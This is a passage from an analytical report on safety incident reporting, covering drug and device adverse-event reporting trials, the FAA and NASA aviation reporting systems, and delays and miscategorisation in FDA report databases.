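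*Managing psychological 'blind spots'*, from Alliance Manchester Business School, describes a project with 170 inspectors from Britain's nuclear, environmental and rail regulators. Some inspectors practised considering several explanations, examining their own assumptions and inviting colleagues to disagree, while a comparison group trained in research methods. The inspectors valued the exercise, but the school gives no figures on whether their judgement improved, and it warns that one session may not be enough.

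An investigator who has not read a slanted account does not have to correct for it. MacLean recounts a 2006 study by Dror and colleagues in which five fingerprint experts re-examined prints they had earlier judged to match. The researchers told them the prints came from a case in which the suspect had been misidentified. Three now said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

Blind review would prevent this kind of influence. A regulator could ask one staff member to assess the pump's data and the nurse's description before reading the manufacturer's conclusion. This requires the regulator to have those materials separately. If the manufacturer has already merged the hospital's account into its own report, the reviewer may have little to assess without also seeing the manufacturer's conclusion.

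### Encouraging doctors to report

Biased reading matters only for incidents that someone has reported. Drug regulators depend on doctors to report suspected adverse drug reactions (harmful effects of a drug at its normal dose), but doctors don't report most of them.

Figueiras and colleagues (2006), in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, ran a trial with all the National Health System doctors in northern Portugal. They randomly assigned whole areas, which makes trained doctors less likely to influence untrained colleagues nearby. The 1,388 doctors in four areas received a one-hour visit about reporting, tailored to needs identified in an earlier study, while the 5,063 doctors in 11 other areas received no visit.

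The visits increased reporting about tenfold, but with so few areas the estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from fourfold to 28-fold. Reports of serious reactions increased about sixfold. Reports of unexpected reactions, from which a regulator has most to learn, increased about 30-fold, although that figure is even less certain. The effect was largest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for a year.

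Reporting was still low after the tenfold increase. Before the visits, these doctors sent 7.6 reports a year for every 1,000 of them. The visits added about 90, so the new rate was roughly one report a year for every ten doctors.

In this trial, encouraging reports did not bring in mostly false alarms. Reactions with a strong causal link to the drug made up 71% of the doctors' reports before the visits and 72% of the reports that the visits added. But the share of serious reactions fell, from 57% of the earlier reports to a third of the added ones.

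Later trials mostly agree that training works, but found smaller effects. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) combined five randomised trials and found that training multiplied the odds of a report by 4.7. The table gives its results by time since training. A value of 1 means no effect, and values in parentheses are not statistically significant.

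| Months after training | Workshops: all reactions | Workshops: serious reactions | Phone calls: all reactions | Phone calls: serious reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | (1.4) | (1.7) | (2.5) |
| 12 | 3.5 | 4.1 | (2.5) | (1.8) |
| 16 | 3.1 | 2.6 | (0.7) | (0.8) |

Workshops lost most of their effect within eight months but still made a difference after 16 months, while phone calls had no clear effect beyond the first four months. Results varied widely between trials, and four of the five trials took place in Portugal, so the average may not apply elsewhere.

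*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, a Cochrane review by Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), covered 15 studies, not all of them randomised. According to the summary in *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Chiang, Rode and Sarkar, 2025), training combined with report forms and reminder cards tripled reporting, and in one study a standard form at hospital discharge doubled it. The Cochrane reviewers had low certainty in both results.

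Letters and emails alone mostly made no difference. In *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions*, Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt (2011) sent three one-page letters to staff at 77 of 151 Swedish primary care units. According to Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues, the letters had no significant effect on the number of reports.

More intensive campaigns can increase reporting sharply for a while. In the Israeli trial *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* (2020), one hospital used posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders, and its reporting rose to 74 times that of two comparison hospitals before gradually falling. With only three hospitals, the researchers could not rule out that something else about the first hospital contributed.

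The pump example shows how much more a regulator can learn when nurses report more injuries. Suppose that nurses report only 10% of the 1,000 injuries, while hospitals still pass on 60% of the reports they receive and the manufacturer passes on 90%. The regulator then learns of 54 injuries. If training triples the nurses' reporting, the regulator learns of 162. If the law instead makes hospitals and the manufacturer pass on everything, but nurses still report only 10%, the regulator learns of 100. Training nurses would not, however, make reports arrive sooner or change how the manufacturer describes the cause.

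### Testing the reporting channel

In all these training trials, researchers encouraged people to report, and a trial in Uganda also varied the means of reporting (Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues, 2025, *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*). The researchers trained health workers at 367 facilities to report adverse drug reactions on paper or through a web form. At a randomly chosen half of the facilities, they also introduced a phone app that sent reports directly to the national drug regulator.

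Facilities with the app reported 1.73 times as many reactions, and the difference lasted for at least two years. Most of the increase came from reports of reactions that were not serious. Reports of serious reactions were 1.22 times as frequent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kiguba and colleagues suggest that health workers tend to report serious reactions whatever the method. Even so, 205 of the 367 facilities sent no reports, and many reports of serious reactions lacked basic details such as when the reaction began.

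The app also shortened the route slightly, because officials had to collect the paper forms and take them to the regulator. But every facility could already report directly through the web form, and health workers' reports didn't pass through a drug company on the way to the regulator. The trial therefore tested convenience more than routing. Alruwaili, Abu-Huwaij and Khaleel (2026), in *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention*, introduced reporting by QR code together with training at a Saudi hospital and compared staff before and after, so their design can't separate the effect of the QR code from that of the training.

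A search found no experiments that randomly assigned real incident reports to go first to the manufacturer or first to the regulator. The search was not exhaustive and did not cover field experiments on pollution reports. Such a trial looks feasible for medical devices. The FDA could ask a random selection of hospitals to send it a copy of each injury report when they notify the manufacturer, and leave the manufacturer's duties unchanged. It could then count the injuries that only the hospitals reported, measure how much earlier their copies arrived than the manufacturers' reports, and compare the hospitals' and manufacturers' accounts of the cause.

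## What happened when reporting rules changed

Regulators sometimes change a reporting rule for everyone at once. Comparing the number of reports before and after may show the rule's effect, as long as nothing else changed at the same time. Something else usually did, so these natural experiments need more careful interpretation than a randomised trial.

American aviation changed its reporting rules several times between 1968 and 1985. Most of the changes concerned who received reports and whether that body could punish the people who sent them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules, but it also runs air traffic control. When a pilot reports a confusing instruction from a controller, the FAA is in much the same position as a pump manufacturer receiving a report about its own product.

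### Immunity for near misses in the air

Pilots who narrowly avoid a collision may have broken a rule, which gives them a reason not to report it. In 1956 the government tried promising them confidentiality, according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Voluntary Pilot Report of Near Mid-Air ("Near-Miss") Collision*, the notice that later ended the scheme.

In 1968 the FAA went further and promised to take no action against anyone involved in a near mid-air collision that someone reported, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explains that the FAA had learned many near misses went unreported because people feared punishment. Because the promise covered everyone involved, a pilot could report a near miss without getting the other pilot or a controller into trouble. The FAA would keep names from the public on request, but it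 asked for the reporter's name, address and signature on its form, so it knew who had reported.

The FAA planned this as a one-year study, extended it to the end of 1971, and then let the immunity lapse. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) still encouraged reports and said that the agency's response would be corrective rather than disciplinary, but this was a statement of intent and not the formal promise pilots had before.

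Neither circular gives the number of reports, so they do not show whether reporting fell when the immunity ended, or by how much. The FAA concluded from running the scheme that people's willingness to report had depended significantly on the agency's ability to protect their anonymity, according to 1975 guidance cited in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). Many people who had supplied information for the FAA's near-miss research in these years believed that the agency had manipulated the data or left some of it out.

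### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, high winds forced TWA Flight 514, bound for Washington, to divert to Dulles airport. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 miles away. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only nearer the airport. The controller considered the crew responsible for avoiding high ground. The plane hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

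Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and discovered it only after landing, according to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the reporting system NASA later set up. The pilots reported the mistake through United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its other pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The usual account of why aviation needed a national reporting system explains only part of the failure that preceded the crash of TWA Flight 514. *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* reproduces long extracts from the 1975 report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. Before the crash, the US Air Force and TWA had told the FAA that pilots might misinterpret the phrase "cleared for the approach". FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any possible misunderstanding.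 The NTSB did not accept this. It concluded that the FAA had known about the confusion for several years, and it listed the agency's failure to resolve it as a contributing factor.

It is less clear whether the FAA also heard about the United incident. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), it did, but nobody had an accepted way to spread such news. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes Linda Connell, a former director of the NASA system, as saying that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". Both accounts come from NASA, which later took over the job, and the NTSB extracts do not mention anyone telling the FAA. If the accounts are right, the FAA received the news but failed to pass it on.

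Two NTSB members doubted that the wording was to blame, because they thought the existing rules already required the controller to give the crew a minimum altitude. Even so, United's warning might have saved the TWA flight, since it alerted pilots to a trap on that particular approach.

### From the FAA to NASA

The FAA opened its own Aviation Safety Reporting Program in the spring of 1975. It promised not to penalise people who promptly reported an incident, or anyone else involved, unless the event included a crime, an accident, reckless flying, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. After six months the programme had received no reports, according to AOPA. Eisenbraun writes that it ran for about a year "without result".

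In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed NASA's system from 1980 to 1996, blames pilots' misgivings about giving sensitive information to an enforcement agency. Connell recalls that the airline pilots' union told the FAA the system would not work if the FAA received the reports. In August 1975 the FAA agreed to have NASA receive them instead. NASA studies aviation safety but cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence.

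NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) recorded 1,464 reports in the first three months. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000.

This comparison is unusually informative because the FAA offered nearly the same immunity both times. But the recipient was not the only difference.

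| | FAA's programme, 1975 | NASA's system, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the reports | FAA | NASA |
| Whose penalties the FAA waived | Everyone involved | Everyone involved |
| Pilots' and controllers' organisations | Mostly opposed | Urged members to take part |
| Names of airlines and aircraft models in the database | Allowed | Removed |
| Reports | None in six months | 1,464 in three months |

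From August 1975, people considering a report could also have decided to wait and send it to NASA. The jump in reports therefore reflects the combined effect of a neutral recipient, industry support, better protection for airlines and perhaps some saved-up reports. The industry support probably depended on the change of recipient, since most of the organisations had opposed the FAA's version.

Pilots and other aircrew sent 62% of the early reports, and air traffic control staff sent 34%. Many of those controllers worked for the FAA, so they were in effect telling another agency about problems in their employer's system.

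More than 99% of the reporters identified themselves, which Billings and colleagues took as evidence that reporters trusted NASA to protect their names. Reporters also had a practical reason to give a name and address, because NASA sent them a receipt proving they had reported.

### One report, step by step

Suppose a pilot in 1978 misunderstood a clearance and descended too low, but landed safely. The pilot filled in NASA's form, wrote a name and telephone number on a detachable strip, and sent the form within five days.

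A pilot or a lawyer with aviation experience first checked whether the report described a crime or an accident. If it did, NASA sent it, with the reporter's name still attached, to the Justice Department or the NTSB and sent a copy to the FAA. NASA also looked for urgent dangers and handled those reports first, but it did not check for violations of the flying rules.

An expert analyst then read the report and could call the pilot with questions. About 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. The analyst then removed the strip, mailed it back as a receipt, and deleted any other detail that could identify the pilot, the airline or the aircraft. NASA aimed to do all this within 72 hours. It entered the remaining text in a database and destroyed the original after 45 days.

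NASA kept reporters' names just long enough to telephone them with questions, which addresses the FDA's objection to anonymous device reports. After that, neither NASA nor the FAA could contact the reporters.

The immunity worked through a separate file that held the date, time and place of each incident but no names. If a controller had told the FAA about the low descent, the FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether it held a report of that incident. If NASA did, the FAA waived penalties for everyone involved, except in the same serious cases as before.

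NASA also issued alert bulletins about dangers that someone could fix, such as a slippery runway or an out-of-date chart. It sent 130 in the first three months, and the FAA and others had replied to 108 of them by mid-August 1976.

| Reply to the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Alert lacked information, was apparently wrong, or described no system problem | 27 |
| Still under investigation, or outside the FAA's powers | 11 |
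| Action already in progress when the alert arrived | 19 |
| Action taken or planned | 51 |

One early alert described a misunderstanding much like the one that preceded the TWA crash. A flight descending towards Philadelphia had been told to cross a certain point at 6,000 feet. The next controller cleared it to 5,000 feet without meaning to cancel that restriction. The FAA replied that, three weeks before NASA's system opened, it had sent controllers a notice telling them to restate such restrictions or cancel them explicitly. It later sent another notice, and several airlines and their trade association also took action. The FAA already knew of the problem, but the news now spread beyond the regulator, which had not happened in 1974.

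Langhorne Bond, who headed the FAA in 1979, said its regional directors all thought the system had given them no significant useful information they did not already have. This is hard to reconcile with the 51 alerts that led to new action or plans, although some of those alerts may have concerned minor problems. Bond had a better argument about speed and reliability, because much of the data that reached the FAA was nearly a year old and the FAA could not verify it. NASA's analysts do not verify it either. Reynard explains that their mandate forbids them to contact anyone but the reporter to check a report.

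NASA's system gives the FAA candid accounts of why people made mistakes, but no reliable way to establish the facts of a particular case. NASA also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of incidents. Reynard accepts that compulsory reporting may produce more data, but expects the data to be more superficial.

Mandatory reporting makes most sense where someone could discover that a report is missing. An inspector can compare a hospital's reports with its records of patient deaths, but a pilot who misunderstands a controller and lands safely may leave no record. That is one argument for treating hospitals differently from pilots, as Congress did with device reports in 1990. According to Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, voluntary reporting has not worked well in healthcare because incidents went unreported and analysts could not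 compare the data.

By the early 2000s, many airlines also ran internal programmes like United's, under agreements with the FAA and the pilots' unions. NASA warns that these airlines may be tempted to suppress unflattering information, as manufacturers may be when reports go to them first. Most of the programmes supported sharing their reports with NASA, which reduces the risk of another warning staying inside one airline.

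### Narrowing the immunity

In March 1979 Bond proposed abolishing the waiver of penalties. NASA would still have hidden reporters' names, and the FAA would still not have used their reports against them. But the FAA could have punished a violation it learned of in some other way, even if someone had reported it to NASA.

Bond argued mainly that the immunity hindered enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 actions against airline pilots, but the immunity blocked another 116. Bond also complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

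That was sensible advice for the pilots, as Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting would predict. A report to NASA carried no penalty, because NASA did not tell the FAA who had sent it, and filing one removed most penalties if the FAA learned of the incident another way. Pilots therefore had reason to file even when discovery was unlikely.

Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed how much enforcement had suffered. About 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA did not or could not ask NASA within 45 days. Burton attributed another 40% to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. A check of about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978 found a matching report in only 175 cases. The immunity therefore rarely interfered with investigations overall, although the loss among airline pilots was substantial, with 116 cases blocked and 324 completed.

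Pilots' and controllers' organisations predicted that reporting would collapse. The president of the airline pilots' union said that nobody would provide detailed information and "then have the FAA build a case against him". Eisenbraun points out that the union president misunderstood the plan, since the FAA would never have seen the pilot's report. But a misunderstanding can harm a system that depends on trust as much as a real threat can.

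The two sides compromised, and a narrower waiver took effect on 1 July 1979. It protected only the person who filed the report. That person had to prove that they had filed within ten days, and the violation had to be inadvertent. The waiver did not cover anyone the FAA had already found in violation, and later only findings from the previous five years counted. The FAA could still finish its investigation and record a violation, though it imposed no fine or suspension.

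Reporting increased after the change. NASA had received about 16,000 reports in the slightly under three years before it, or roughly 5,500 a year. When Reynard wrote, the program had operated for more than 19 years and received over 297,000 reports, which implies an average of about 17,500 a year since the change. By 1997, NASA was receiving about 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997).

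These averages could hide a temporary drop in 1979 and 1980. The new rule may also have raised the number of reports without revealing more incidents, because one report had previously protected a whole crew and the controller, and from 1979 each person had to file separately to be protected. Air traffic also grew over the same period.

Still, the organisations' strongest prediction was wrong. Reynard suggests this is because a reporting system could conceivably start without a waiver of penalties, but not without a guarantee that the regulator will never use a report against the person who sent it. The 1979 compromise strengthened that guarantee by writing it into the FAA's regulations. People also report for reasons other than the waiver. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with breaking a rule.

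Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to serve both learning and punishment, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. Aviation pursues both by using separate channels. NASA collects accounts of mistakes, while the FAA investigates violations it learns about from other people.

### More reports or more danger

The FAA made two counts of near mid-air collisions for the same years, which offers a rare chance to distinguish, at least partly, between better reporting and growing danger.

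In 1981 the government dismissed about three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers after a strike. Moore (1987) wrote in *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, that over the next few years the FAA often cited a falling number of near misses as evidence that flying was as safe as before. The Aviation Consumer Action Project, a campaign group, did not believe this. It obtained the original field reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that a significant number had never reached the database.

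The FAA then found that local offices had not sent some reports to headquarters, and that headquarters entered the others only after an inspector had investigated them. Inspectors never investigated some of these, so headquarters never entered them. From January 1985 the FAA required local offices to forward every report as soon as possible and headquarters to log it on arrival. Inspectors then had 90 days to investigate. The FAA also revised its figures for the two previous years.

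| Year | Near misses in the original count | After the revision or under the new procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 286 | 475 |
| 1984 | 299 | 589 |
| 1985 | | 758 |

The original count had missed 40% of the reports in 1983 and 49% in 1984. Pilots had sent those reports directly to the regulator, so they went missing within the agency. Direct reporting prevents manufacturers from filtering reports, but a regulator can still filter them itself. This one had an interest in a low count because it also ran air traffic control.

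Near misses appear to have risen by 154% from 1984 to 1985 if the original 1984 figure is used, but by 29% if the revised one is used. Better record-keeping therefore accounts for almost two-thirds of the apparent rise.

The remaining 29% is harder to explain. The FAA had put new emphasis on near misses in 1985, which may have encouraged pilots to report them. Air traffic was also growing. The FAA insisted that nobody should compare figures from before and after the change. Moore made the comparison fairer by leaving out 19 near misses from 1985 that came from other kinds of report.

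Pilots also decide for themselves what counts as a near miss, since the FAA set no maximum distance between the aircraft. The GAO's *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989) makes a similar criticism, describing the data as largely subjective and limited to reported incidents.

The FAA classed a near miss as critical if the aircraft came within 100 feet of each other. Critical near misses involving commercial aircraft rose from 36 in 1985 to 48 in 1986, which worried the NTSB. This is better evidence of growing danger than the total number of near misses, because the FAA used the same procedure in both years and pilots are probably less likely to overlook such a close encounter than a mild one. But the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the increase.

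By contrast, there were 24 actual collisions in 1985, the second-lowest total in 20 years, and none involved an airliner. This is only weak reassurance, because collisions are too rare to reveal a modest change in risk within a year or two.

Organisations can also be too quick to treat a rising number of reports as good news. NASA expected more than 100,000 reports in 2023, 52% more than in 2020, and called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", as AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported. But airlines flew far less in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the increase from the 94,302 reports of 2017 is only about 6%. Without the number of flights and an independent measure of incidents, neither comparison can show whether pilots had become more willing to report.

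A regulator that plans to change a reporting rule can prepare for this problem. The FAA's local offices had kept the original reports, so the agency could see what the new procedure would have recorded in earlier years and revise its figures. A device regulator that began taking copies of hospitals' injury reports could keep counting manufacturers' reports separately. If the combined total then rose but the manufacturers' reports did not, that would suggest the regulator was hearing about injuries it used to miss.

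## What device and drug report databases show

The FAA could work out how many near-miss reports it had lost because its local offices had kept the originals. Researchers who study medical products rarely have such originals to check against, so they work mainly from the FDA's databases of reports it has received. For devices, this has been the public Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE). Manufacturers send more than 95% of its reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). For drugs, it is the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS).

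Reports usually include dates, a category and a written description, so researchers can measure how late many of them were and check whether the category fits the description. They need other data to estimate how many incidents were never reported.

### How late manufacturers report

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined the 4,432,548 initial reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they counted the days from when the manufacturer said it had heard of the event to when the FDA received the report.

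Ma and colleagues made a similar count for drugs in 2015, summarised in Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported*. The count covered 1.6 million reports, from January 2004 to June 2014, of serious adverse events that did not appear on the drug's label. Manufacturers must report such events within 15 days.

| Time from the manufacturer's hearing to the FDA's receipt | Devices (30-day deadline) | Drugs (15-day deadline) |
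|---|---|---|
| Within the deadline | 71.0% | About 90% |
| Late, but within 180 days | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Date missing or invalid | 15.5% | No figure |

Some accounts of the device study overstate its main result. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, opens with the claim that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That figure combines 600,497 late reports with 685,094 that had no usable date, some of which may have arrived on time. The share of late reports is between 14%, if all the undated reports were on time, and 29%, if none were.

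Two-thirds of the late device reports took more than 180 days, whereas slow paperwork alone would probably have made most of them late by only days or weeks. Many also came in large batches. Schneider describes one glucose monitor that accounted for 7% of all late reports, or about 42,000. Its manufacturer sent other reports on time throughout, then sent all the late ones in the same month that it recalled the device.

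Three companies filed 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). Becton Dickinson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of service records, not from customer complaints. The company said it had gone back through 2 million records, some dating from 2018, after an inspection in March 2020. If so, it had overlooked these events in its own files and had not deliberately withheld them. The FDA still learned of them late, and because hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, it may have had no other way to learn of many of them.

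Becton Dickinson's explanation also points to a weakness in the measure, which relies on dates that manufacturers enter themselves. The same report can count as late or on time depending on whether the company dates its knowledge from the original service record or from the day it reread that record. Some reports counted as on time were probably late, because MAUDE does not mark the urgent events that have a five-day deadline. A report of one that arrived on day 20 would count as on time. The measure also leaves out any delay before the manufacturer learned of the event.

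Reports of device-related deaths were late less often than reports of other device events. The counts in the press release imply that 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. For drugs, however, Ma and colleagues found that manufacturers were more likely to delay reports of deaths than of other serious events, according to The Hospitalist's *Reporting delays are illegal, dangerous*. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that 40,464 of the 160,383 late drug reports concerned a patient who had died.

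Routing may explain part of this contrast. A device manufacturer knows that the hospital has probably told the FDA about a death too, which in Kaplow and Shavell's model gives it more reason to report. A drug manufacturer has less reason to expect this, because doctors and patients report drug deaths to the FDA only if they choose to. But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Companies may give each device death special attention because such deaths are rare, and a few huge batches of injuries and malfunctions could also have produced the gap. Among device reports with valid dates, those for the highest-risk class were late more often (22.4%) than those for the lowest (6.9%).

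Everhart and colleagues recommend that the FDA require a notification date on every report, publish a list of companies that often report late, and use its existing powers to punish them. Ma and colleagues suggest asking people to report drug reactions directly to the FDA. Direct reporting would have helped with the glucose monitor, but copies of hospitals' reports might not have, because people mostly use such monitors at home.

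### Deaths filed under other categories

Even a report filed on time may get little attention if it is in the wrong category. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021), by Lalani and colleagues, describes a search for miscategorised reports in MAUDE from the end of 1991 to April 2020. A program that recognised phrases such as "patient expired" found 290,141 reports that appeared to describe a death or serious injury. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths and the other 138,996 as injuries, malfunctions or something else.

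The researchers then read 1,000 randomly chosen reports from the second group and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. Applied to the whole group, this gives about 31,552 deaths in other categories, or 17% of all the deaths:

31,552 / (151,145 + 31,552) = 17%

A report's category affects who reads it. Lalani and colleagues write that the FDA routinely reviews every report filed as a death, but not every report of an injury or malfunction. An FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency reviews every report. By 2021 the FDA received about 150,000 device reports a month, up from about 65,000 in 2014, so staff are unlikely to have read all of them with equal care.

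Some of the 31,552 reports were probably in the right category. A reporter should file an event as a death if the device may have contributed or if the cause of death is unknown, but many patients die of the illness for which they needed the device. Heart pumps and dialysis supplies were among the products that appeared most often in the search. Lalani and colleagues checked whether the patient had died, not whether the device might have contributed, which is harder to establish from a short description. Their 17% is therefore closer to an upper limit on misfiling than an estimate of it, though the search could not have found deaths that manufacturers left out of their descriptions.

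When a patient dies and the manufacturer files the report as a malfunction, it has in effect decided that its device did not contribute to the death. The FDA can overrule that decision only if someone reads far enough into the report to notice that the patient died.

### Summary reports outside public view

For about two decades, the FDA allowed manufacturers to keep many reports out of MAUDE. Under its alternative summary reporting programme, a manufacturer could ask for an exemption that let it send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. The FDA granted 108 exemptions between 1997 and 2019, according to *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* by Jeff Shuren, who headed the agency's device centre. Shuren said the summaries had let staff concentrate on new and poorly understood risks.

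In March 2019 journalists at KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, revealed how many incidents had gone into the summaries. The FDA ended the programme that June and published the data. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, including 2.4 million involving blood glucose meters and 2.1 million involving dental implants. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's own total was more than six million. The journalists counted each report number only once, which may explain the difference.

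Surgical staplers show how misleading the public record could be. MAUDE held only 84 reports of harm from staplers when the FDA had received nearly 10,000 stapler reports in summaries. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, surveyed leading surgeons after he saw a stapler malfunction. More than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had, according to KFF Health News. The small number of public reports made little sense to Kwazneski because he did not know that the manufacturers had a reporting exemption.

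The FDA had received reports of these incidents, so they were not under-reported in the usual sense. But doctors choosing a stapler could not see the reports, and neither could researchers looking for patterns that the FDA had missed. The summaries also left out what had happened to patients. The FDA had too much to read and chose to accept less detail about familiar faults. That is reasonable as long as the faults really are familiar and the agency notices when they become more frequent or more serious.

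The FDA may not have checked the summaries closely. Manufacturers were not supposed to include deaths in them, except for cardiac arrests linked to certain older heart valves. KFF Health News found 176 deaths, 59 of which did not qualify for that exception, and only eight of the 59 appeared to have been revised later. The FDA replied that it normally contacted manufacturers about ineligible events, sometimes required a public report, and had withdrawn some exemptions over repeated cases. Medtronic said that one of the 59 patients, who had used its insulin pump, had died of a stroke and pneumonia, so the manufacturer had again judged the cause.

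The FDA began winding the programme down in 2017, when it told manufacturers to file a public companion report giving the number of events in each summary. It still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports through the programme in the first nine months of 2018, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*.

Summary reporting continues in a more open form. Since August 2018, manufacturers have been able to report certain malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, in quarterly summaries that appear in MAUDE. When the programme began, 87% of device types were eligible. A single entry may represent dozens of malfunctions, so counting entries gives too low a total. FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* explains that the database now has a separate field for the number of events.

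### The same drugs by two routes

Drug reports allow a closer comparison of routes, because patients and health workers can report a reaction either to the FDA or to the drug's manufacturer. Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2016), in *Completeness of Serious Adverse Drug Event Reports*, compared the two routes using about 847,000 reports the FDA received from 2013 and 2014. They called a report reasonably complete if it gave the patient's age and sex and the date of the event. According to Pharmafile's *Pharma adverse event FDA reports are inadequate*, 85% of serious reports sent directly to the FDA met this standard, compared with 49% of those from manufacturers.

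The groups differed greatly in size. Only about 29,000 of the reports came directly from patients and health workers, according to the French drug bulletin Prescrire. People who seek out the FDA's form may also be unusually careful. A doctor who fills it in can consult the patient's notes, whereas a manufacturer may have only a brief telephone call or a report from a foreign subsidiary.

Some companies did much worse than others. At four of them, no more than 15% of reports were reasonably complete, according to Drug Topics' *Incomplete AERs compromise drug safety monitoring*. If relaying someone else's account inevitably lost this information, companies should have lost it at more similar rates. Their own procedures must have mattered too, unless those four had far worse sources than the rest.

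A later study, *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions*, narrowed the comparison to three classes of diabetes medicine. It scored 17,897 reports from Canada and the United Kingdom between 2014 and 2023 on a longer list of details. The percentages below use different measures for the United States than for the other two countries, so only the gaps within each row are comparable.

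| Reports | Sent directly to the regulator | Sent by companies |
|---|---|---|
| US, serious reactions to all drugs | 85% | 49% |
| Canada, diabetes medicines | 82% | 57% |
| UK, diabetes medicines | 80% from consumers, 82% from health professionals | 69% |

In both countries, consumers were about as good as health professionals at supplying basic facts. This weakens the argument that an expert needs to tidy up patients' reports before a regulator reads them, at least where those facts are concerned. These facts matter because without an age, a sex and a date, a regulator can hardly tell whether two reports describe the same patient, and it must do that before it can estimate how many cases both routes missed.

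Severity complicates such comparisons because people usually fill in forms more fully for serious reactions. In FAERS, 68% of serious reports included the patient's age, compared with 38% of non-serious reports, according to *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*. Moore and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only serious reports.

A complete report may still be wrong about the cause. Manufacturers should have an advantage in finding it, particularly with devices they can take apart, but they often don't examine the device. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million adverse events in MAUDE from 2015 to 2019 and found that manufacturers had reported evaluating the device in 37% of them. Hospitals may have thrown the device away or left it in the patient. Whatever the reason, in nearly two-thirds of cases the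 FDA did not get the manufacturer's evaluation, which is the best justification for telling the manufacturer first.

### Incidents that nobody reports

All these studies start with reports that reached the FDA. To estimate how many adverse events never reach it, researchers have to find the events independently, for example by reviewing the records of every patient on a ward, and then check how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from hospitals and general practice. The median study found that 94% of adverse drug reactions had gone unreported.

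Most of that loss happens before any company is involved. If doctors and patients report 6 of every 100 reactions, a manufacturer that suppressed half the reports it received would keep at most 3 more from the regulator. This suggests that changing the route will recover only a small part of what regulators miss unless it also persuades more people to report. Manufacturers' behaviour still matters, because the few reactions that doctors do report may well be the most alarming.

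A regulator doesn't need every one of the 94 missing reports, either. An intensive search of patients' records turns up many mild and familiar reactions, and the FDA would learn little from another thousand reports of nausea from a drug known to cause it. Hazell and Shakir called for more research on how under-reporting affects public health decisions.

Comparable figures for devices are harder to find. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had ever come across an adverse event involving a device and about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different sets of surveys, whose results varied widely. They also count people rather than events, so a nurse who saw ten failures and reported one would count as having reported. The share of events reported is presumably lower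 than the surveys suggest.

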